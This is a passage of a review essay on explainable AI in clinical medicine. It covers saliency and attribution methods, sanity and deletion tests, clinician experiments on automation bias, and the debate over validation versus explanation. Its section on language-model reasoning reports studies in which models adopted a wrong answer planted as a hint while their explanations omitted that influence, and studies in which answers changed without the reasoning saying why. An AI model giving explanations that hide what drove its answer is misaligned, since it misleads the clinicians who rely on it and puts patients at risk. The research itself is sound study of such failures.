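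LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works without access to the classifier's internals. It divides an image into patches of similar pixels, then repeatedly hides a random selection of them and records the classifier's output. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 of these altered images for each explanation. LIME then fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from which patches were visible, and it highlights the patches with the largest weights. The method also works on laboratory results and text. The weights apply only to the case being explained, and they can change with the user's settings, such as patch size.

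### Dividing a prediction among the findings

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.10 for a patient with neither of two findings, 0.30 with finding A alone, 0.20 with finding B alone and 0.60 with both. For a patient with both, SHAP has to divide the extra 0.50 between A and B. How much each finding adds depends on which one the model learns of first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders:

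| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B first, then A | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

A receives 0.30 and B receives 0.20, which together make up the 0.50. For n findings, the share of finding i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of findings that leaves out i, and v(S) is the predicted risk when the model is given only the findings in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those findings come before i. The number of sets doubles with each added finding. The 46 features of the pneumonia data would give about 70 trillion sets, so programs use shortcuts or estimate the shares from a sample.

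The shares don't show how the findings work together. In the example, A and B would raise the risk to only 0.40 if their separate effects added up. The other 0.20 appears only when both are present, and SHAP gives half of it to each. A different model, which predicted 0.40 for A alone and 0.30 for B alone, would produce the same shares for this patient. A doctor who sees only that A's share is 0.30 therefore can't tell whether the prediction without A would fall to 0.20, as in the first model, or to 0.30, as in the second.

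She also can't conclude that A is making the patient ill. If A is an order for blood cultures, cancelling it would lower the predicted risk without helping the patient. Applied to the pneumonia model, SHAP would correctly show that asthma lowered a patient's prediction, and a reader could easily think this means asthma protects people. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that a feature with a high SHAP value may be a stand-in for something nobody measured.

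A patient can't lack an age or a blood pressure, so SHAP typically represents a missing value by filling in values from a comparison group. The shares therefore depend on who is in that group. Padmanabhan and colleagues note that the "average" patient in a dataset may not resemble a typical clinical case. They also advise against using SHAP to compare individual patients from different subgroups, and report that its values can be unstable for patients near the decision threshold.

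### Concepts and stored cases

Radiologists describe a lung nodule by features such as a spiky edge, and concept-based methods test whether a network responds to these features. The best-known is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). A researcher collects images of nodules with spiky edges and a control set without them, and passes both through the network. TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that best separates the two sets. It then calculates, for example, the fraction of malignant nodule scans for which a small step in that direction would raise the malignancy score.

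TCAV can test only concepts for which someone has collected examples, so a researcher who never suspected chest drains would not discover that a classifier relies on them. A later method, ACE, automatically groups similar-looking image segments and treats each group as a possible concept, though an expert still has to work out what the segments have in common.

Another approach is to show the doctor similar cases. Some systems retrieve them after the prediction, while others make the comparison part of the classifier. Chen, Alfred and colleagues (2024), in *Intersection of Performance, Interpretability, and Fairness in Neural Prototype Tree*, tested a chest X-ray classifier of the second kind. A neural network processes the X-ray and passes the result to a decision tree. At each branch point, the program checks whether any part of the X-ray closely resembles a stored image patch, and uses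 the result to choose the next branch. Trees with 15 branch points outperformed a standard opaque network on one dataset, and trees with 31 did so on two others. Even with the larger trees, a doctor would need to follow only five comparisons per patient.

Those comparisons do determine the answer, whereas no post hoc method can guarantee that its explanation shows what determined the answer. But the network measures resemblance using its internal numbers, so a doctor may see two similar shadows where the network is matching the sharpness of the images.

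The table compares these methods with the written rationales of language models. Another method, used in the skin cancer audit, alters photographs to show what would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer.

| Method | What it shows | What it needs | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Regions that raised the score | Access to the network's internal values | Coarse, and does not identify what in the region mattered |
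| LIME | Patches or inputs that affected one output | Many repeated runs of the classifier | Changes with the user's settings |
| SHAP | Each input's share of one prediction | Many repeated runs and a comparison group | Hides joint effects, and readers mistake shares for causes |
| Concept-based (TCAV) | Whether a named feature raises the score | Example images of the feature, and internal access | Misses features that nobody thought to test |
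| Stored cases | Past images that resemble the new one | Well-chosen cases, sometimes a specially built model | The resemblance may not be the one a doctor sees |
| Written rationale | An argument for the answer | A language model | May leave out what changed the answer |

### Scrambled networks and planted shortcuts

If an explanation reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the heat maps at each stage. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of these labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its heat maps should differ from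 those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Guided Backprop's maps barely changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. With integrated gradients, another method, the pattern of positive and negative values had lost its relation to the original after the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, but the outline of a bird was still visible, so someone looking at the picture would probably not have noticed anything wrong.

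Two years later, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) ran the weight test on chest X-rays. It compared eight heat map methods on two public datasets, one of collapsed lungs (10,675 images) and one of pneumonia (14,863). Five methods failed on the collapsed lungs and two on pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed on both. Guided Backprop also passed on both, which contradicts the earlier result.

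Part of the reason may be the pass mark Arun and colleagues used. A method passed if scrambling the network changed a map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray would. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the task matters too. It used images that each contained a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both simple gradients and Guided Backprop highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps clearly differed from those of a random network. In an ordinary photograph, the object that determines the label often has the strongest edges as well, so a map from a random network can look right by accident.

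The experiment resembles a test with a planted shortcut, in which someone adds a mark to every positive image and checks whether the explanation highlights it, because the researchers knew which object each network had to use. Both methods did well, but a digit has a definite position in the image. Even a faithful heat map cannot single out the tint that affected the skin cancer classifiers or the sharpness that distinguished the COVID-19 images, because both are spread over the whole picture.

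### Pointing to the right place

Arun and colleagues also checked how well the heat maps matched the areas that radiologists had marked. They treated each pixel as a prediction and scored each map from 0 to 1, with higher scores for covering the marked area and little else. For comparison, they trained separate networks to mark the disease and made an average map from the marked areas in all the other patients' X-rays.

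| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of other patients' marked areas | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to mark the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

On both datasets, only XRAI's maps agreed with the radiologists significantly better than the average map did, which ignores the patient's own X-ray. But XRAI also failed the weight test on both datasets, meaning its maps depended too little on what the network had learned.

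Arun and colleagues also compared maps from two networks with the same design, trained separately on the same task. For most methods, the maps differed considerably. The researchers count this against the methods, but two networks can reach similar accuracy by using different features, in which case faithful maps should differ.

Saporta and colleagues (2022) added a comparison with radiologists. For their benchmark, CheXlocalize, one group of radiologists outlined the findings on chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, and a separate group located the same findings. The heat maps were less accurate than the second group. Chapagai and colleagues reused this benchmark in 2026 with two classifiers of their own. They counted a hit if the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline. Across 520 findings, the hit rate was 57.5% for a conventional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer,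 a newer type of network. The radiologists scored 88.8%.

Three-dimensional scans can be even harder for explanation methods. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist reviewed 150 Grad-CAM maps from a conventional 3D network. Only 37 highlighted the right slice of the scan, and none pointed to the core of the lesion.

A map can be faithful even if it matches the radiologists poorly. If a network detects collapsed lungs by the chest drain, a faithful map will highlight the drain instead of the lung. Tests of location are still useful, because many people use heat maps to find disease and assume that a map that highlights the wrong place will warn them of a mistake.

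Chapagai and colleagues tested that assumption. They trained both classifiers on X-rays from the NIH and ran them on new images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the classifiers flagged were false alarms. For each flagged finding, the researchers measured how strongly the heat map was concentrated on the chest, then scored how well this measure separated correct flags from false alarms. As with an AUC, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

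For the conventional network, the measure scored 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The classifier's confidence (how far its output was above the threshold) scored higher at all three sites, between 0.61 and 0.69. In Hanoi, 57% of this network's flags were false alarms. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50%. A rule combining the two measures, fitted at the NIH, worked less well in Hanoi than confidence alone, because flags with more concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often at the NIH.

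The measure is crude, since a map that highlights the wrong lung still counts as concentrated on the chest. But Chapagai and colleagues explain the result convincingly. A confident false alarm happens when the network finds strong evidence for a disease that isn't there, and that evidence is usually in the chest, as it is for a real case. Both of their networks passed the weight test of Adebayo and colleagues, so the maps did depend on what the networks had learned, but even a faithful map may not reveal that the answer is wrong.

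### Hiding the highlighted regions

Deletion tests are a more direct check of faithfulness. The researcher hides parts of an image one at a time, starting with the most highlighted, and records the classifier's confidence at each step. If the explanation is faithful, confidence should fall faster than when the parts are hidden in random order. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the most highlighted parts first.

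Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, used both tests to compare seven heat map methods on a breast MRI classifier, and found that the results depended on how they hid the regions. They tried replacing the regions with black, white or the darkest value in the image, and removing them from the network's calculations, which is possible in a transformer. The table gives the classifier's average confidence during deletion for some of the methods, where lower is better.

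| Order of deletion | Replaced with black | Removed from the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

When the regions are covered with black patches, the methods seem no better than a random order, and HiResCAM does slightly worse. When the regions are removed properly, all three methods are clearly better than random. Poolpol and colleagues suggest that the black patches made the scans so unlike the training data that the classifier's confidence fell sharply no matter which regions were hidden. A developer could make a method look useful or useless by choosing what replaces the hidden regions. The classifier was weak, with an accuracy of 57% across three categories, so the ranking of methods may not hold for better classifiers.

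*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) applied a similar test to vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. Heat maps for these models often show "attention", the internal weights that control how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the calculation. The researchers divided each chest X-ray into 256 patches, hid them one at a time and recorded how much the model's answer shifted. They then compared a map of these shifts with the attention map.

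For MedGemma, a medical model, the correlation between the two maps was −0.10, and for two retrained versions it was −0.05 and −0.17. Patches with more attention therefore tended to have slightly less effect on the answer. On a second dataset the correlations were about +0.06, also close to zero. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a higher correlation of +0.14, but the image had almost no effect on its answers, which were the same 99.1% of the time when the model had only the text of the question.

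Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the failure is specific to vision-language models, because two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed their location tests. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it seems, because they do not report the patch-by-patch correlation for the classifiers, and in an insertion test one classifier's heat map scored 0.690, only slightly above the 0.666 for a random order.

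### The written reasoning of language models

Language models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is more text from the same model, even though it looks to a doctor like the most natural kind of explanation. It may lead to the answer, or it may only justify an answer the model would have given anyway.

A misleading hint can help show whether a model's explanation is faithful or merely plausible, much as a planted shortcut does for an image classifier. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to three commercial models: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then added a line to each question that gave a wrong option as the correct answer.

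| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Chose the wrong option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanation mentioned the hint | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

A model that follows instructions might reasonably adopt an answer that a user states as fact, but it is harder to defend an explanation that omits the user's influence. A doctor who types in a colleague's mistaken guess could get back a fluent clinical argument for it, with no sign that the guess had changed the answer. Subtler cues had less influence. When the researchers gave three worked examples in which the right answer was always option B, the models rarely chose B on the next question unless it was correct.

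The evidence on models trained specifically to reason at length is mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study that found three such models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than ordinary language models. That study used general-knowledge questions and only one type of hint, in which the user suggests an answer.

Afolabi and colleagues also asked the models to support each step of their reasoning with a quotation from the question. When they blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again, the answer changed in only about 10% of cases. The models may not have relied on the steps they gave, but exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a good doctor would also keep the answer after losing one of them. The researchers add that removing a step corrected mistakes at a higher rate than it caused them, but these rates come from two very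 different groups, since ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct. Overall, each model was slightly less accurate with the quotations blacked out.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed the medical facts given to a model. They reversed the severity of a condition, negated a symptom, or altered the patient's age or sex, then checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the change and whether its answer changed. In one example, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic". The model's reasoning still discussed the acute form, and the model recommended the same drug.

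Across eleven openly available models, the reasoning did not mention the edit and the answer did not change in 72.9% of cases. In another 7.6%, the reasoning mentioned the edit but the answer stayed the same, and in 2.9% the reasoning mentioned it and the answer changed. In the remaining cases, about 17%, the answer changed although the reasoning never mentioned the new fact. These cases are the most worrying, because a doctor reading the explanation would not know what had changed the answer.

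The 72.9% is harder to interpret. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models were usually right not to change it. A model might also take a new fact into account without mentioning it. Xu and colleagues therefore deleted or altered steps in the written reasoning and had the models continue from there. Accuracy hardly changed for most of them. They also asked nine of the models to answer without any reasoning, and the typical model did just as well.

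From this they conclude that the reasoning is "decorative", meaning it does not drive the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what drove the answer. Decorative reasoning can still be useful, because a doctor can check each statement against the patient's chart and may catch an error.

The share of edits that registered nowhere varied widely between models, from 26% to 96%. It was 51% for a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Most of the eleven models were small by commercial standards. The study also included GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but the researchers had saved only these three models' answers, so the 72.9% does not cover them.

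The clinicians also assessed 75 edited questions together with the models' new answers, and both considered 10 of the changes harmful. In one, the patient's symptoms suggested sepsis, but the model switched to a non-urgent answer after an edit to the demographic details.

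## Do explanations help doctors catch errors, and is testing enough without them?

Even a faithful explanation protects patients only if the doctor reading it notices when the classifier is wrong. Researchers have asked clinicians what they want to know about these classifiers and have tested in experiments how clinicians use explanations.

In the interviews, clinicians ask less about how the software works than about which patients it learned from. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Most interviewees wanted clinicians to be able to compare their own patient with those in the training data, which requires knowing where the data came from, how many patients it covered and whom the developers had left out. They also wanted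 measures of accuracy more relevant to clinical decisions than the AUC, and specific warnings about misuse. Mingels and colleagues mention INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk that breast cancer will return after treatment has ended. It led to inadequate recommendations when researchers used it to guide the choice of first treatment.

For *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025) spoke to 20 clinicians in Germany and Switzerland about implants that read brain signals and adjust their own stimulation. Nine saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm, and only three asked, without being prompted, for formal explanation methods such as rankings of the most important inputs. Seven wanted clear safety limits on what the device could do.

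Thresholds and established standards came up in interviews about software that infers a patient's mental state from phones and wearable sensors. *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* (Rai, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports how many of 20 clinicians raised each condition for trusting the software. Eight said the output should agree with other sources they trusted, six wanted clear criteria for how the software classified patients, and five wanted evidence of extensive and representative training. Only one asked to see which variables had contributed to a result. Rai and colleagues consider the wish for agreement risky, because people may overvalue an output that confirms what they already believe.

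These samples are very small. Mingels and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks, and all eight of their clinicians worked in academic or specialist centres. The counts show how many clinicians brought up a topic, not how many would agree if asked. Clinicians may also prefer information that wouldn't help them catch a mistake.

### Heat maps that pointed to the bones

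Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians catch mistakes, in a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states took part online between April 2022 and January 2023. Each worked through nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged separately whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Their accuracy was the share of these judgements that were correct.

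Participants assessed the first two cases without AI, and their baseline accuracy was 73%. The next six cases came with a classifier's predictions, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

Some predictions came from a standard classifier and others from classifiers that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased classifier gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the team trained a model to predict age and presented it to the clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. The model's heat maps highlighted the bones, which are often less dense in old people, instead of the lungs.

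The table shows how accuracy changed from the baseline, in percentage points.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased classifier | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased classifiers, about 62% of clinicians' judgements were correct without heat maps and 64% with them, so the heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost. Without heat maps, most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have, and the heat maps did little to correct this.

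These heat maps correctly showed that the classifier was using the bones, and the researchers had expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the classifier. Jabbour argues that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Someone who takes the coloured area as a rough guide to where the disease is may not realise that it shows a problem with the classifier.

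*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) describes a related problem that critics call the interpretability gap. A heat map shows only where the evidence lies, so people tend to assume that the classifier found whatever they would have looked for there.

The experiment was an online survey, so participants didn't face the pressures of a ward, but they also couldn't examine the patient again. The participants were younger than average, and clinicians with more training in imaging might have understood the heat maps better. But the bias was meant to be obvious, and a real shortcut, such as the tint of a photograph, would usually be harder to spot.

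### Automation bias

The fall in accuracy with the biased classifiers is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. According to the review, the clearest measurement of the effect in medicine comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

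In that experiment, 27 radiologists used the standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
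|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection, but even the very experienced readers misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The figures don't show how often this happens in clinics, because the AI was imaginary and made far more mistakes in the second part than the first 10 cases had led the readers to expect.

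A doctor may give the same wrong answer as the software because the case is hard enough to mislead both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) measured how often this happens by hiding the AI's suggestions from doctors in some consultations. When doctors could see a wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). Most of the matches might therefore have occurred even if doctors had not seen the suggestion. The difference of about 17 points was not statistically significant, although a sample this small could easily miss a real effect.

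Asking clinicians whether they trust a system is a poor way to detect automation bias. Participants in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mostly of nurses, gave wrong recommendations lower trust scores on average but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classified skin images and relied mostly on their own judgement. The dermatologists may have been less influenced by AI advice because they were specialists doing a familiar task, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

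### When explanations helped

Other experiments have had better results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and 23 of 34 reported better decisions. But only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong answers. Two found that they did, one found no effect, one had mixed results, and two found that explanations made clinicians more likely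 to accept wrong answers. In one of those last two, clinicians accepted the classifier's answer in 86% of the cases that it had deliberately been made to get wrong.

The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, and 33 involved ten or fewer clinicians. Some studies also compared AI plus an explanation with no AI, so the prediction itself may have produced the benefit. One study avoided this problem by having 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with a prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. The improvement from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

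Written explanations did better in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), a randomised experiment in which radiologists made 2,020 assessments of cases with images. One group had no help. The others saw a language model's diagnosis alone, a list comparing several possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 12.2% compared with no help, 7.2% compared with the diagnosis alone, and 9.7% compared with the list.

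The written reasoning of language models often does not reflect what produced their answers, but a radiologist can use it without knowing whether it does. If the text mentions fluid at the base of the left lung, she can look for the fluid on the image. A heat map over the ribs doesn't give her a statement about the patient to check, so to use it as a warning, she has to work out what it implies about the model.

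Written reasoning did not help in every experiment. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians first diagnosed a case alone, then saw a language model's answer, and finally saw its reasoning too. When the model's answer was biased, their diagnoses often failed to improve or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The size of the effect is extremely uncertain, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio running from about 7 to nearly 7,000. Rare blood diseases are also a hard test, because a doctor who doesn't know the disease has little to check the reasoning against.

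### Why average accuracy can mislead

Explanations can make doctors more accurate on average but worse at catching a model's errors. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists with heat maps were more accurate overall but overruled the model's mistakes less often.

Suppose a doctor is making yes-or-no diagnoses with a classifier, and an explanation makes her more willing to accept its output, whether or not it is correct. Because there are only two possible answers, overruling the classifier always corrects a wrong output and always replaces a right one with an error.

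| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs she accepts | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs she accepts | 50% | 70% |
| Correct diagnoses per 100 patients if the classifier is right for 80 | 74 | 78 |
| Correct diagnoses per 100 patients if the classifier is right for 50 | 65 | 60 |

With the better classifier, the doctor makes four more correct diagnoses per 100 patients when given the explanation, despite catching only 6 of the classifier's 20 errors instead of 10. With the worse classifier, the doctor makes five fewer. In this example, the explanation helps only if the classifier is right more than two-thirds of the time. A trial at a hospital where the classifier works well could therefore show that explanations help, while doctors at another hospital would be better off without them.

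Several of the results fit this pattern. Ud Din and colleagues describe studies in which explanations improved accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong. Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), cites one clinician study as evidence that explanations improved overall performance, but also lists it among three that found over-reliance or a similar bias. The review links such problems to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring.

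In a study of 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer, more elaborate explanations were harder to understand and made diagnoses less accurate. Ud Din and colleagues consider this one of the more reliable studies in their review. Only one study in that group was a live deployment, in which 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps during their normal work. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses, so the system neither helped nor caused harm through automation bias.

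Some types of explanation do seem to help clinicians find errors. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) compared three ways of explaining a system's assessment of how far a cancer had spread. One let radiologists catch errors in individual lesions, but not check how the system had combined the lesions into a stage. The two studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that found a safety benefit both used systems designed to make people think again. One system added deliberate friction to the decision, and the other presented contrasting explanations.

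Explanations seem most useful when they contain a specific claim that the doctor has the skill and time to check against the patient, though this is an inference from studies of different diseases, tasks and clinicians. A proper test would vary the type of explanation, the time available and the doctor's experience in one experiment, and report doctors' accuracy separately for cases the classifier got right and cases it got wrong.

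### The argument for relying on tests

If explanations often fail to expose errors, doctors could perhaps rely on thorough testing instead. Holm calls this the Validation View, which holds that a clinician is justified in using an opaque classifier's output once the classifier has met the safety and reliability standards for drugs and devices. The opposing Explanation View holds that the clinician must also be able to understand why the classifier produced that output.

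A 2019 paper by the philosopher Alex John London and a 2021 paper by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam are much-cited defences of validation. According to Holm, their main argument is that medicine already depends on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribe some drugs because randomised trials have shown that they work, even though decades of research haven't explained how. Ghassemi and her co-authors want developers to test classifiers in as many different populations as possible and to show that patients' health improves.

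London adds that a convincing reason can be wrong. Surgeons long preferred to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

The Michigan experiment supports this side's doubts about explanations at the bedside. But it also shows that a classifier's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of a doctor using it. In the emergency department, an accurate model changed nothing. Testing without explanations is therefore enough only if it includes the people who will use the software. The comparison with drugs supports this, since a drug trial measures what happens to patients who receive the treatment. Most tests of classifiers only compare outputs with labels in old records, and the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk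 would have passed such a test.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of 34 publications on the dispute, quotes London's answer to the asthma example. He argues that the model correctly predicted deaths under normal care. If it had also received data on each patient's treatment, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care.

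He is right about what the model predicted. But the records included so few untreated asthma patients that a model might not have had enough cases to learn from. Someone also had to realise that the treatment data mattered, and the project's doctors did so only after reading the rule. A randomised trial of the model in use could have exposed the problem too, but only after some asthma patients had gone home without the care they needed.

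### The argument for reasons

People who want explanations as well as testing disagree about where the explanations should come from. In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin criticizes post hoc explanations as strongly as Ghassemi and her co-authors do. Holm quotes her view that they "must be wrong", because they misrepresent how the opaque model reached its output. Rudin would use readable models instead, and she denies that opaque ones are necessarily more accurate. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, also prefer models that are readable by design. The Michigan results concern heat maps, so they do not count against this position.

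Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, also prefer readable models where possible, but they defend post hoc methods too. They argue that thorough testing should happen in any case, so nobody has to choose between testing and explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients and can quickly become outdated. Explanations could help developers discard an implausible model before it reaches a trial. Cinà and colleagues also question the comparison with drugs, pointing out that only specialists may operate an X-ray machine because its users need to understand enough to control the ways it can fail.

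The argument that explanations help developers catch errors has good support. Investigators found the asthma rule, the left-right markers and the word "discharge" by looking inside models or applying explanation methods, and they had time to follow up their suspicions. Holm notes that some critics of bedside explanations accept their value during development. It is harder to resolve the disagreement over whether explanations help a doctor who has only a few minutes for one patient.

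Test results describe groups of patients, but a doctor has to decide whether the patient in front of her is an exception, as the 70-year-old man with dementia was. His doctor could correct his NEWS2 score because she saw that it included 3 points for new confusion. If an opaque classifier had used the same mistaken entry, she could not have detected the mistake from the classifier's excellent results on thousands of other patients.

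Cinà and colleagues think explanations are more likely to help with such records than with images. A doctor who learns that a prediction depends on a patient's weight and blood sugar can judge whether that makes sense. This is plausible, but the Michigan experiment and the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed used medical images, so they cannot show whether it is true. A doctor might also accept a wrong prediction because the listed inputs sound reasonable.

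Holm's own argument is about consent. He borrows an example in which an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her how accurate the system has been, but not why it ranks this operation above the alternatives. Holm argues that a patient needs that reason to share in the decision. More accurate predictions would not supply it, and the reader experiments do not test his argument because they measured diagnoses rather than conversations with patients.

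### The comparison with guidelines

The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* argues that opaque classifiers are acceptable when a clinician makes the decision but not when the system decides alone, mainly because patients should be able to understand and challenge decisions about their care.

The review's most original argument is that doctors can treat an opaque classifier's output the way they treat clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct supporting evidence, yet doctors use them every day, weighing each one against everything else they know about the patient.

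The comparison correctly describes how doctors ought to use a classifier, but a doctor can inspect a guideline in ways that an opaque classifier doesn't allow. The sepsis panel reported that the evidence behind its advice on antibiotics was of very low certainty, and it specified the conditions under which the advice applies. A doctor who disagrees with a recommendation can therefore say which part she disputes, but with a risk score of 0.8 she can dispute only the number.

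The review also argues mathematically that the best readable model can never be more accurate than the best model overall, because readable models are a subset of all possible models. This is true, but it doesn't establish how large the gap is, and the gap may be zero. In the pneumonia study, the readable model was slightly more accurate than the opaque ones that the researchers compared it with. The argument also depends on developers measuring the right thing, and the asthma pattern improved measured accuracy while making the model dangerous.

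The review's conclusion rejects the idea that explanations will lead clinicians to correct the software, citing evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. But the same evidence also weakens the case for letting clinicians supervise opaque systems. A doctor who cannot tell when a prediction is wrong gives the patient someone to question but may not prevent the error.

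The review suggests one check that needs no explanation of the output. A doctor can compare her patient's age, ethnicity and other characteristics with those of the patients in the training data, as the Dutch clinicians asked to be able to do. This could reveal that the classifier had learned from very few patients like hers, but it would not reveal a mistyped temperature or an error in recording whether the patient was confused.

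### Reviewing an AI's decisions

A physician could also supervise an opaque system by reviewing its decisions. For example, an AI might issue acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of treatments. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, review prescriptions for the next 400 patients after they take effect, and then check a weekly sample.

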